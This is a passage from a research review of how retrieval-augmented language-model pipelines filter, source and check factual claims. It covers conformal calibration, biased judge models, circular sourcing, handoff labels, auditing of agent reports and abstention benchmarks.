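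If the filter removes every claim from an answer, the answer contains no false claims and counts as a success. The target α therefore limits errors as a share of all questions, while selective risk measures them as a share of non-empty answers. Suppose α is 10% and the filter empties 600 out of 1,000 answers. The guarantee allows 100 answers with errors, and if all 100 are among the 400 remaining answers, the selective risk is 25%.

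Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on models given a reference text that contained or implied the answer. At strict targets, the filtered answers were often empty or had too little information to be useful. They propose reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, how many of those are fully correct, and how many still contain enough information to answer the question. They also found that small entailment models scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

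*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) tries to preserve useful content by favouring whole answers whose claims score well, rather than deleting claims from a finished answer. It sets the threshold by calibration and reports more useful answers at the same target, especially when the claims depend on one another.

### When one claim depends on another

Filtering claims one at a time can remove a premise that another claim depends on. For example, an answer might say that Apple's headquarters are in Cupertino, that Cupertino is on Pacific time, and that the headquarters are therefore on Pacific time. If the filter removes the second claim because it scored low, the conclusion is still true, but the answer no longer supports it.

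Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) give a similar example from algebra in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*. The filter removes the second of two expressions for the slope of a line but keeps the next step, which sets them equal. They call an ordered list of claims coherently factual if a reader can deduce each claim from earlier claims, the question and an accepted body of knowledge.

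To apply this definition, the method has GPT-4o draw a dependency graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. Each claim gets a risk score based on how rarely it appears in five alternative answers. At each risk level, the program keeps the claims that score low enough, then removes any that depend on a dropped claim. An answer with *m* claims yields at most *m* + 1 candidate versions, from empty to complete.

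Calibration then finds, for each calibration answer, the highest risk level *r* up to which every version of the answer is coherently factual. The cutoff q̂ is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest value of 1 − *r*. For a new question, the program outputs the fullest version whose risk level is below 1 − q̂. This version is coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α.

A simpler fix is to filter each claim separately, then delete any remaining claims that depend on a removed one. This also restores coherence, but it often removes more claims than the target error rate requires, because the program set its threshold before the extra deletions.

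On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the graph method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90% of them. Filtering claims one at a time missed its targets under the stricter definition. At a target error rate of 10%, 64% of the graph method's error-free answers contained the correct final result, the same share as with single-claim filtering.

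The filtered solutions were also better starting points for a second attempt. Before filtering, 28% of GPT's solutions contained an error. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the model its filtered solutions and asked it to fill in the gaps.

| Target error rate for the filter | Errors after completing a coherent solution | Errors after completing a singly filtered solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% | 26.0% |
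| 10% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 18.8% |

On the reasoning word problems in FELM, the graph method came close to its targets. Single-claim filtering did better than on MATH but fell short of every target. A chain in which each claim depends on the one before it also did better than on MATH, so these problems may have a more linear structure.

The FELM result is less certain than the MATH result because its annotators judged single claims on the assumption that the graph was right, while the MATH annotators judged whole filtered solutions without relying on the graph. The lower bound on correctness holds even with a poor graph, but only if the labels used for calibration are sound. All of the first ten graphs from GPT-4o met the formal requirements, compared with four of the first ten from the open model Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o struggled with long answers, and for biographies it drew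 nonsensical graphs with circular dependencies, since one fact about a life rarely follows from another. A pipeline that walks a knowledge graph has an easier task, because the path records which fact led to the next.

The system in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) checks each step of a scientific argument as the model writes it and tries another continuation if the step fails, so that later steps don't build on the error. The paper reports 91.7% scientific validity at a target error rate of 10%. A guarantee of this kind holds only if the calibration runs include the same checks and retries. Calibration runs for a pipeline that admits a fact and then searches from it must likewise include those admissions and searches, because each admitted fact changes which facts come up next.

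### What the guarantee does not cover

Exchangeability fails when the new questions differ in kind from the calibration questions. A threshold set using questions about famous people may be too low for obscure ones, about whom a model can be consistently wrong. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee failed to hold when the data shifted and when they added distracting material. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that changing the settings used to run a model can alter the distribution of its scores and invalidate the earlier calibration, even if the questions stay the same. A developer who changes the model, the search engine or the prompt should therefore calibrate again.

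The guarantee also applies only to the average over questions, not to any particular question. Suppose 80% of the questions concern well-known entities and 20% concern rare ones. A system that is right 98% of the time on the first group and 58% on the second meets a 90% target overall, but a user who asks only about rare entities would get a wrong answer 42% of the time. Calibrating each group separately can help, but it requires labelled examples for every group.

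The stated probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the long-run success rate of a particular cutoff depends partly on which examples were drawn. With 99 examples and a 90% target, that rate has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so 87% or 93% would not be unusual. Rubin-Toles and colleagues used only 50 calibration examples, which makes the spread wider.

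A claim counts as "correct" if the annotators' reference entails it. Mohri and Hashimoto allow this reference to be anything from a single answer to everything a Google search can find. The filter can keep false claims and still meet its target if the reference is wrong. If the reference is incomplete, true claims count as errors and push the cutoff up. With a reference like Kang and colleagues' Wikipedia collection, which had no support for 76 to 96% of the correct facts, many calibration answers would pass only if the filter removed every claim. If more than about 10% of the calibration answers had an unsupported claim at the top of the confidence scale, a 90% target would force the filter to remove almost everything, including most of the true facts.

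## How can the check on sources go wrong?

The thresholds and guarantees above depend on a judge model's verdicts about whether a passage supports a fact. The judge model may be biased or inconsistent. Several passages may repeat one weak source, making a guess look like a consensus. An agent may also leave out a sound verdict when it summarises its findings for the next agent.

### Models that grade their own completions

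Kang and colleagues also ran TGComplete on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-V3 rated 33.7% of the facts it had filled in on CWQ as strictly entailed by their passages. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 14.13% of the same facts.

DeepSeek-V3 was the more lenient judge of its own completions, but Qwen was more lenient when TGComplete ran on Qwen2.5-7B. A fixed difference in strictness can't explain why each model judged its own completions more leniently than the other model did.

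Qwen was not as lenient towards the facts that GoG had generated with it, possibly because TGComplete uses the model twice on the same text, first to pick a candidate from a passage and then to judge whether the passage supports it. A model that misreads the passage the first time may well misread it the same way again. This could not happen with most of GoG's facts, because they had no passage.

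Across 1,314 verdicts, the two judges agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.554. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which matters when judges reject most facts. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of facts. They would agree on 82% of facts by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.554 would mean that they agree on about 92%. Even then, the second judge would accept only about six of every ten facts that the first accepts.

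Judges favour their own output in other settings too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that ranked answers to medical questions placed its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) replaced written answers with sets of story constraints that ten models had chosen from a shared pool, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. The preference disappeared under blind judging. But a set's score rose when the researchers labelled it as the judge's own and fell when they labelled it as another model's, regardless of which model had chosen it.

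Hiding authorship protects against the effect of labels but not against a judge model's bias toward familiar text. Kang and colleagues avoided both problems in their published figures by using a different model as judge, but TGComplete's own check lacks this protection.

### Independent judges also disagree

Even with a separate judge, the result depends on which judge is used. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same cited answers from literature-review systems. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the checker. The checkers mostly agreed on which citations were sound, but not on which to flag. Among the three checkers the study compared directly, agreement on flags was 0.27 to 0.30, so two checkers that each flagged 100 citations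 would have only about 27 to 30 in common.

The researchers also tested the checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had labelled.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own check | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

An admission policy that used AttrScore-3B would accept nearly half of the unsupported claims, while one that used DeBERTa-NLI would reject three quarters of the supported ones.

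Errors of this size could also distort the provenance gap. If the judge in that measurement recognised only 46% of genuine support, as GPT-4o did here, and never accepted a false match, the smallest gap would really be about 48% instead of 75.9%, and the largest about 92% instead of 96.4%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often that judge misses real support, but it suggests that the lower end of the range is much less reliable than the upper end.

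Most of the disagreement comes from where each checker sets its cutoff between supported and unsupported claims. Goo and colleagues compared the scores behind the verdicts of three of the checkers and found that each scored a supported claim above an unsupported one 87 to 90% of the time. They therefore propose keeping an imperfect checker and using conformal calibration to set its cutoff from citations that people have marked as unsupported. Flagging every citation that scores at or below this cutoff catches, on average, at least a target share of the unsupported ones.

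The researchers calibrated this rule on questions about research papers, and it met its target on held-out labelled examples. The rule can miss the target if unsupported citations in real use are harder to spot than those in the calibration set. It also doesn't limit how many sound citations the system flags, so a weak checker could meet the target by sending almost everything to a human.

Judges do much better on some tasks than others. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a judge checked clinical claims against exact quotations. On 70 pairs, its kappa was 0.86 with one human annotator and 0.81 with the other, about the same as the 0.85 between the two annotators. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with people on 80.4% to 95.0% of claims. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported.

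*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found the opposite tendency in long reports. Its judge and human researchers agreed only 69% of the time on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not. Short quotations leave less room for interpretation than long reports, which may explain part of the difference. A judge that performed well on one kind of evidence therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

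### Citing a document and being influenced by it

Even when a judge correctly finds that a cited passage supports an answer, the model may have taken the answer from somewhere else. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, try to measure this by removing one retrieved document at a time and generating the answer again. Each document gets an influence score between 0 and 1:

φ = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the citations)

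A document counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question and at least a fixed minimum. Each document then gets one of four labels, depending on whether it is influential and whether it is on the citation list.

| | Influential | Not influential |
|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| **Not cited** | Uncited influential | Low influence |

In one example, the question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model received ten documents, answered correctly that both were American, and cited the two right articles. By the influence test, however, it had used only one of those articles, along with seven of the eight documents it did not cite.

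This example is weaker than the labels suggest. The average influence score was 0.97, so no document can have scored below about 0.65, and the "hallucinated" citation was weak only compared with the others. An average that high also means the new answers shared almost no words with the original, whichever document was missing. Rewording could have caused this even if every answer agreed that both men were American.

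Faizan and Alharthi did not measure influence on their full set of 7,405 questions, because regenerating every answer would have taken about ten times as much computation. On that set, 53.5% of answers were correct. Citations scored 71.6% for matching the expected article titles, but a matching title doesn't show that the passage supports the claim.

Removing one document at a time can also miss real influence. If two documents each give Cupertino's time zone, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so both will look unimportant.

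Whether the model actually used the passage it cites hardly matters to someone checking a fact, because a passage that establishes the fact does so either way. It matters more when a source turns out to be false, because a developer who uses the recorded citations to find answers to withdraw will miss any that the source influenced without being cited.

### Five pages, one guess

A pipeline can also treat a claim as better supported than it is, even when the judge is right about every passage. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested this with invented claims, which models could not know from training. In one example, several web pages give 1204 as the founding year of the town of Veramoor. The pages cite one another, and their only original source is an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini called the date "widely documented", while Claude Opus traced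 it to a single anonymous guess.

The benchmark has 100 cases like this, each with five pages that all depend on one weak origin. Of these cases, 96 have a matched control in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim. The model is prompted to answer the question and say how well established the answer is. A judge model then labels whether the answer presents the claim as established. On all 72 answers used to check the judge, its label matched the majority of five human annotators.

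The controls are necessary because a model could avoid the trap by doubting everything. But the weak-origin cases and the controls differ in the wording of their origin pages as well as in their citation links, and many origin pages contain open admissions of guesswork or lack any source.

Jiao and colleagues therefore built a separate test with 100 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair use the same five pages of neutral text and differ only in two citation links. All the pages lead back to a single origin in the first case and to two independent origins in the second. A model that takes account of the links should be more willing to call the claim established in the second case.

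The table shows how often each model called the claim established.

| Model | Main test: weak origin | Main test: independent records | Links-only test: one origin | Links-only test: two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
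| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

In the main test, five models were almost never misled by the weak origin and still accepted most of the controls. But only three of them, GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus, changed their answers sharply when the links alone changed. A preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested separately, did too (18% against 99%).

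Claude Haiku and Sonnet apparently succeeded in the main test by noticing the wording of the origin page. When the researchers rewrote the origins in the links-only test as personal guesses, no model called more than 4% of the claims established, whether there was one guess or two.

Failing the links-only test isn't always a clear mistake, because the neutral origins look like entries in a register and a model could reasonably treat one such entry as enough. The percentages also depend on which model wrote the cases. The same five commercial models were the ones misled by weak origins in every set, but their average rate was 67% on the main set, which Claude Opus wrote, compared with 31% on 30 cases written by o3 and 39% on 30 written by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

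### Seeing the links without using them

Some models could follow the links but did not use them in their answers. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the single origin in 84 of the 100 one-origin cases, yet it called the claim established in 98 of the 100. Among the six models that most often accepted weak origins, 79% of the mistaken answers cited agreement between several sources.

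The researchers tried several remedies on 30 of the weak-origin cases. GPT-4o-mini still classified 22 claims as established when given an explicit map of the citations. A list of the original sources reduced this to 6, and a statement of the type of source behind each claim reduced it to zero. For GPT-4.1-mini, an instruction to trace the sources was enough.

They also collected twenty real cases of circular reporting, including the invented Cameroonian origin of the children's book character Amelia Bedelia. Given only pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Claude Opus presented one. After the researchers added a page that exposed the problem, the counts fell to one and zero. Opus had an advantage because it had sometimes learned in training that a story was false. Twenty hand-picked cases can't show how common circular reporting is on the web.

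Outside the benchmark, pages often copy from others without citing a source, so a pipeline would first have to identify which pages copied from which. TGComplete's agreement score doesn't do this.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) shows that models can rely on superficial cues when judging claims. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of claims after one news report, 62% after three copies from one outlet and 90% after three copies from different outlets. Another judge model accepted 64% after a single report without a note, but rejected every claim, including true ones, when a note said that the reports shared one source. The note therefore acted as a warning and did not simply correct the number of independent sources.

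### Why counting each source once can also be wrong

Telling the model to count each source only once works for exact copies, but reports that share a source can still contain some separate information. For example, one laboratory might publish three measurements with partly independent errors.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) studied artificial problems with an exact right answer. Two sources each issue three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The dependence δ measures how strongly the errors in one source's reports are correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same).

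Shao and colleagues calculate how many independent reports would carry the same weight as three agreeing reports from one source. One report that is right 65% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.86, so a source whose reports count as *w* independent ones multiplies the odds by 1.86^*w*. Starting from even odds, this gives the following probabilities.

| Dependence δ | Worth of three agreeing reports | Probability that the fact is true |
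|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

The instruction to count the source once always gives 65%, which is right only for perfect copies. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly in all 744 test problems, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the same instruction made answers worse at δ = 0 and improved them at δ = 1. A developer should therefore test whether the instruction improves answers for the model and kind of evidence in question, not just whether the model follows it.

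Medical evidence has this mixed structure. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing clinical studies, tells reviewers to link all the publications from one trial while keeping the useful information in each. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave too much weight to separate publications from the same trial, even when they recognised that the papers shared a trial.

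*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share an underlying model, document collection or search tool may provide much less independent information than their three messages suggest. If all three get Cupertino's time zone wrong because they were trained on the same data, a vote among them won't reveal the error.

### What a written summary leaves out

Pipelines often have one agent read the sources and another write the answer from its summary. In LaunderBench's handoff test, the answering model received only the summary. Jiao and colleagues then added a short record stating what kind of source the claim rested on. The table covers the 100 weak-origin cases, and its last three columns show how many answers called the claim established.

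| Model | Weak origins labelled correctly | Own summary only | Own summary and label | Claude Opus's summary and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

When asked for a label, GPT-4o correctly identified the weak origin in 97 cases, but its summaries usually omitted it, and 76 of the resulting answers called the claim established. Adding GPT-4o's own labels cut that number to 3, the same 3 cases it had labelled wrongly. With labels from Claude Opus, all four models avoided every weak-origin claim and accepted every control.

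The remedy moves the risk to the model that assigns the label. GPT-4.1-mini assigned the labels for all four answering models and mistook 41 weak origins for independent sources. The answering models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 answers with a wrong label and in none of the 236 with a correct one.

Keeping the label intact mattered more than its format. A fixed English sentence worked as well as a structured data field. When Opus explained the sourcing in its own words, the answering models still avoided all the weak claims but accepted only 344 of the 384 controls, because the explanations added unnecessary doubts. In all these tests, the answering models received one claim at a time. The labels also had no category for a single sound source that other pages repeat.

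### Where research agents lose their sources

Deep-research systems pass along hundreds of claims. Several agents search the web, take notes and write sections, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find where a claim loses its support. The method distinguishes four errors, illustrated here with invented examples.

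| Error | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Writes something its input does not support | The notes put Cupertino on Pacific time, but the report puts it on Mountain time |
| Uncited input reliance | Relies on a statement that arrived without a citation | A note gives Pacific time without a source, and the report repeats it |
| Uncited output | Uses a cited statement but gives no citation | The note cites a source, but the report doesn't |
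| Insufficient citations | Leaves out some of the citations needed | The fact needs one source for the county and another for its time zone, but the report cites only one |

For each sentence, a judge model looks for supporting text in the agent's input. If it finds enough, it removes any supporting text without a citation and tests the sentence again. It then keeps only the supporting text whose citations appear in the sentence and repeats the test. The first test that fails determines the type of error. To trace an error in the final report, the method starts with the agent that wrote it. If that agent passes, the method moves back to whichever agent supplied the supporting text.

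Hirsch and colleagues applied this to three leading open systems on 20 research questions. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the error rate was 3.8% for extracts from single documents. The researcher agents, which combine several documents into notes, made errors in 70.8% of the sentences checked. The orchestrator's error rate was 30.9%, but it introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 30% of those were hallucinations, and the rest were citation problems.

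The tracing rule itself may raise the orchestrator's share of the errors. The search runs backwards and stops at the first error it finds, so if the orchestrator drops a citation, the error is attributed to it even if the note it used was also false.

The other systems had different weaknesses. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator caused 52.6% of the errors and the agent that writes chapters caused the rest. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and 95% of the errors in its reports were hallucinations. It typically attached an invented statistic to a real source.

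Based on these findings, the researchers separately tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher agents' notes with the original extracts. The other instructed the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Citation recall is the share of claims supported by their cited sources, and citation precision measures whether the citations are relevant.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
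|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 | 87.6 | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7 | 94.1 | 52.4 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6 | 91.0 | 52.6 |

The gains in recall are about five points, but each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points. Hirsch and colleagues report no significance test, so the improvement is plausible but not certain. About 30% of claims still lacked full support after either change.

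The method also depends on a judge model, GPT-5-mini. On 50 sentences, it chose the same error type as human annotators 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the annotators.

### Auditors who read reports instead of records

An auditor who checks a pipeline afterwards can inherit its mistakes. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain in which six agents each handled one step and filed a report. In the faulty runs, a program introduced a defect at one of the first five steps. A separate model then had to name that step, using either the agents' reports or the original documents.

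The contrast was greatest in runs where no agent had named the true origin. With agents based on GPT-4.1 Mini, the auditor found the right step in 4.1% of these runs when it worked from the reports and in 60.3% when it worked from the documents. Random guessing among the five steps would have been right 20% of the time. The 4.1% covers only runs where the reports pointed elsewhere, so it isn't the auditor's overall accuracy, but these are the runs that most need an audit.

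From each report, Arslan then deleted only the clause in which the agent named the step it suspected, leaving the rest unchanged, including the agent's description of what it had observed.

| Agents' model | Agents' suspicion | Accuracy with the clause | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
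| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Deleting the clause hurts when the agents are right, meaning that at least one named the true step, and helps when they are wrong. The overall effect therefore depends on how often they are wrong. For GPT-4.1 Mini, deletion gains 41.2 points when the agents are wrong and loses 14.7 when they are right, so it helps overall if they are wrong in more than 14.7 ÷ (41.2 + 14.7), or about 26%, of cases. They were wrong in 59.5%. For Claude Haiku, the threshold is about 25% and the agents were wrong in 27% of cases, which fits Arslan's finding that overall accuracy barely changed.

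Stronger auditors had the same problem. When the agents were wrong, deleting the clause raised GPT-5's accuracy by 23.1 and 8.5 points with the two sets of agents, and Claude Sonnet 5's by 39.0 and 30.5. In a second simulation, of a software delivery process, the gains were 47.7 and 61.1 points, and accuracy did not detectably fall when the agents were right. The records in that simulation apparently contained enough evidence to find the fault without the agents' opinions.

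The auditor also rarely challenged the agents in runs with no defect. When every agent stayed silent, it accused nobody in 7,996 runs, but when an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of runs with GPT-4.1 Mini and 62.6% with Claude Haiku.

Both simulations are artificial, and Arslan planned the clause-deletion test only after the main study. Still, the results are relevant to the labels that worked well in LaunderBench. A label that settles the question for later readers is useful when it is right, but an auditor who sees it before the evidence may simply repeat it. Arslan suggests storing observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that a pipeline can give the conclusion to the agent writing the answer but withhold it from the auditor.

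## Do current models hold back on their own when support is missing?

Some models usually hold back when support is missing, but others guess or wrongly deny that the thing in question exists. Models differ in this about as widely as they do in tracing copied sources. A model's restraint depends on how confident it is, whereas an admission policy like TGComplete depends on whether there is a source. Even a cautious model will therefore state facts it remembers confidently but cannot source.

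### Questions about later additions to a game

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with Minecraft, a video game that regularly gains new items and creatures. Models could search 2,642 pages of the game's wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 have answers in those pages. The other 300 concern features whose pages appeared later, so models should say they don't know.

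A model could still have learned about the later features in training. To check, the researchers asked the 300 questions without any search. GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, scored highest at 19.8%. Its training data ends in June 2024, so it can only have guessed from the game's older rules. Since no other model did better, the researchers found no sign that any had seen the later pages.

One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Three models each responded differently.

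| Type of response | Model | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | Gemma 4 31B | The passages list only four other kinds, so it cannot answer |
| Denies the premise | Qwen3 32B | The item is not in the game, so it gives 0 points |
| Invents an answer | Llama 3.3 70B | It gives 8 points |

Llama had no search in this example. With search, it admitted ignorance, which counts as a correct abstention. Qwen's denial does not, because it treats a partial source as complete, the error that Min and colleagues studied. A player who owns the armour would notice the mistake, but a pipeline might pass the zero on to its next step.

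### One search helps, but further searches hurt

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models. They ran 13 of them both with and without thinking, a setting that makes a model reason at length before it answers, for a total of 40 configurations. The prompt let models use their own memory as well as the passages. The table shows averages.

| | No search | One search | Up to two further searches |
|---|---|---|---|
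| Unanswerable: admits ignorance | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denies the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answerable: attempts an answer | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Without search, about half of the responses to unanswerable questions were invented. A single search returning five passages made 38 of the 40 configurations significantly more likely to admit ignorance. It also made most of them more willing to attempt the answerable questions, so they had not simply become more cautious. For example, a passage listing four other kinds of horse armour probably makes it easier to notice that copper is missing.

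In the last column, the model judged whether its passages were sufficient and could request more. This significantly lowered the rate of admitting ignorance in 30 configurations and raised it in none, while accuracy hardly changed. For example, when asked about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off, GPT-OSS 120B admitted ignorance after one search. After further searches, it found a page on the Magma Cube, treated the two as the same creature, and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes.

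The extra text may be partly responsible. In a comparison of 11 models, retrieving ten passages at once instead of five lowered the average rate from 56.8% to 51.7%, and repeated searching lowered it to 44.9%. Improving the search by rewriting the query and re-ranking the results also lowered the rate for all 12 models tested, from 54.7% to 49.8% on average, although few of the individual changes were significant. TGComplete's retries carry a similar risk.

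The wording of a question also affects how often models answer that they don't know. Each test question opens with a short scene, such as a player riding a horse across the plains, which draws the search towards familiar pages. With these scenes removed, ten models answered that they didn't know 57.4% of the time, up from 50.9%. Tests that use bare questions may therefore overstate how cautious models are in ordinary use.

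### Size and thinking

Among the 20 open models, larger ones answered more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.60) but were not significantly better at admitting ignorance (−0.24, p = 0.31). Release date made no significant difference across all 27 models. Samples this small could miss a moderate effect, but the gaps between individual models are large. After one search, Gemma 4 31B without thinking admitted ignorance on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and still attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. Qwen3-Next, a larger model, admitted ignorance on 13.0% of the unanswerable questions and more often denied the premise.

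Without search, thinking lowered the rate at which models admitted ignorance by 14 points on average. In more than half of the cases where a model stopped admitting ignorance, it denied the fact instead. For example, a model that lists the kinds of horse armour it remembers may conclude that copper horse armour does not exist. With one search, thinking barely changed the average rate, because the rate rose by 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and fell by 11.6 in the other seven.

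The result for thinking depends on whether denials count as abstentions. Excluding them is more useful for a pipeline, because a denial is itself an unsupported claim.

These results come from one game's wiki, and the models tested do not include any version of Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The prompt also did not warn that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge. Adding that warning would be an easy remedy, but Thakur and colleagues did not test it.

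### Telling a model to use only its passages

A developer can also try to set a policy in the prompt. Thakur and colleagues told six open models, in nine configurations, to answer only from the supplied text, and gave them the single best passage for each question. The models declined 93 to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but they also declined 33 to 78% of the answerable ones. With the usual prompt, which lets models answer from memory, they declined only 5 to 19% of the answerable questions.

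Many of those refusals followed the instruction correctly. The search supplied the passage from which the question had been written for only 46% of the answerable questions. The instruction therefore made the models depend heavily on the search, and whenever it failed, they refused questions they could have answered from memory.

### What the strongest models do without sources

Evidence on newer models comes from a test without search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or abstained (*a*). The two main measures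 are:

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and each wrong answer cancels a right one. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. In November 2025 the best net score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36.

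Scores have risen substantially since then. Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting ambiguous ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' methods description. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

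The difference between these two figures means that Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it did not correctly answer 21%, its hallucination rate is about 57% (51–63%, allowing for rounding). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%.

A high hallucination rate does not always mean many wrong answers, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, for a rate of 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined, it still gets only 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 50%. A low rate also does not show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

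Selective risk, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, is easier to interpret for someone deciding whether to use an answer. Ignoring partially correct answers, Fable 5.2 has a selective risk of 12 ÷ (79 + 12), or about 13%. The results page doesn't highlight an accuracy figure for Gemini 4 Carbon, but a trade-press article, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), places it among models with an accuracy of at least 45%. If its accuracy were exactly 45%, it would give about 2.2 wrong answers per 100 questions, a selective risk of about 5%.

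Which tendency is better depends on how serious an error is. The table shows both models' scores per 100 questions, with one point for each right answer.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 (79 right, 12 wrong) | Model with 45 right, 2.2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 43 |
| 4 | 31 | 36 |
| 9 | −29 | 25 |

The more cautious model scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3.5 times the reward for a right one. If its accuracy is above 45%, this threshold is lower.

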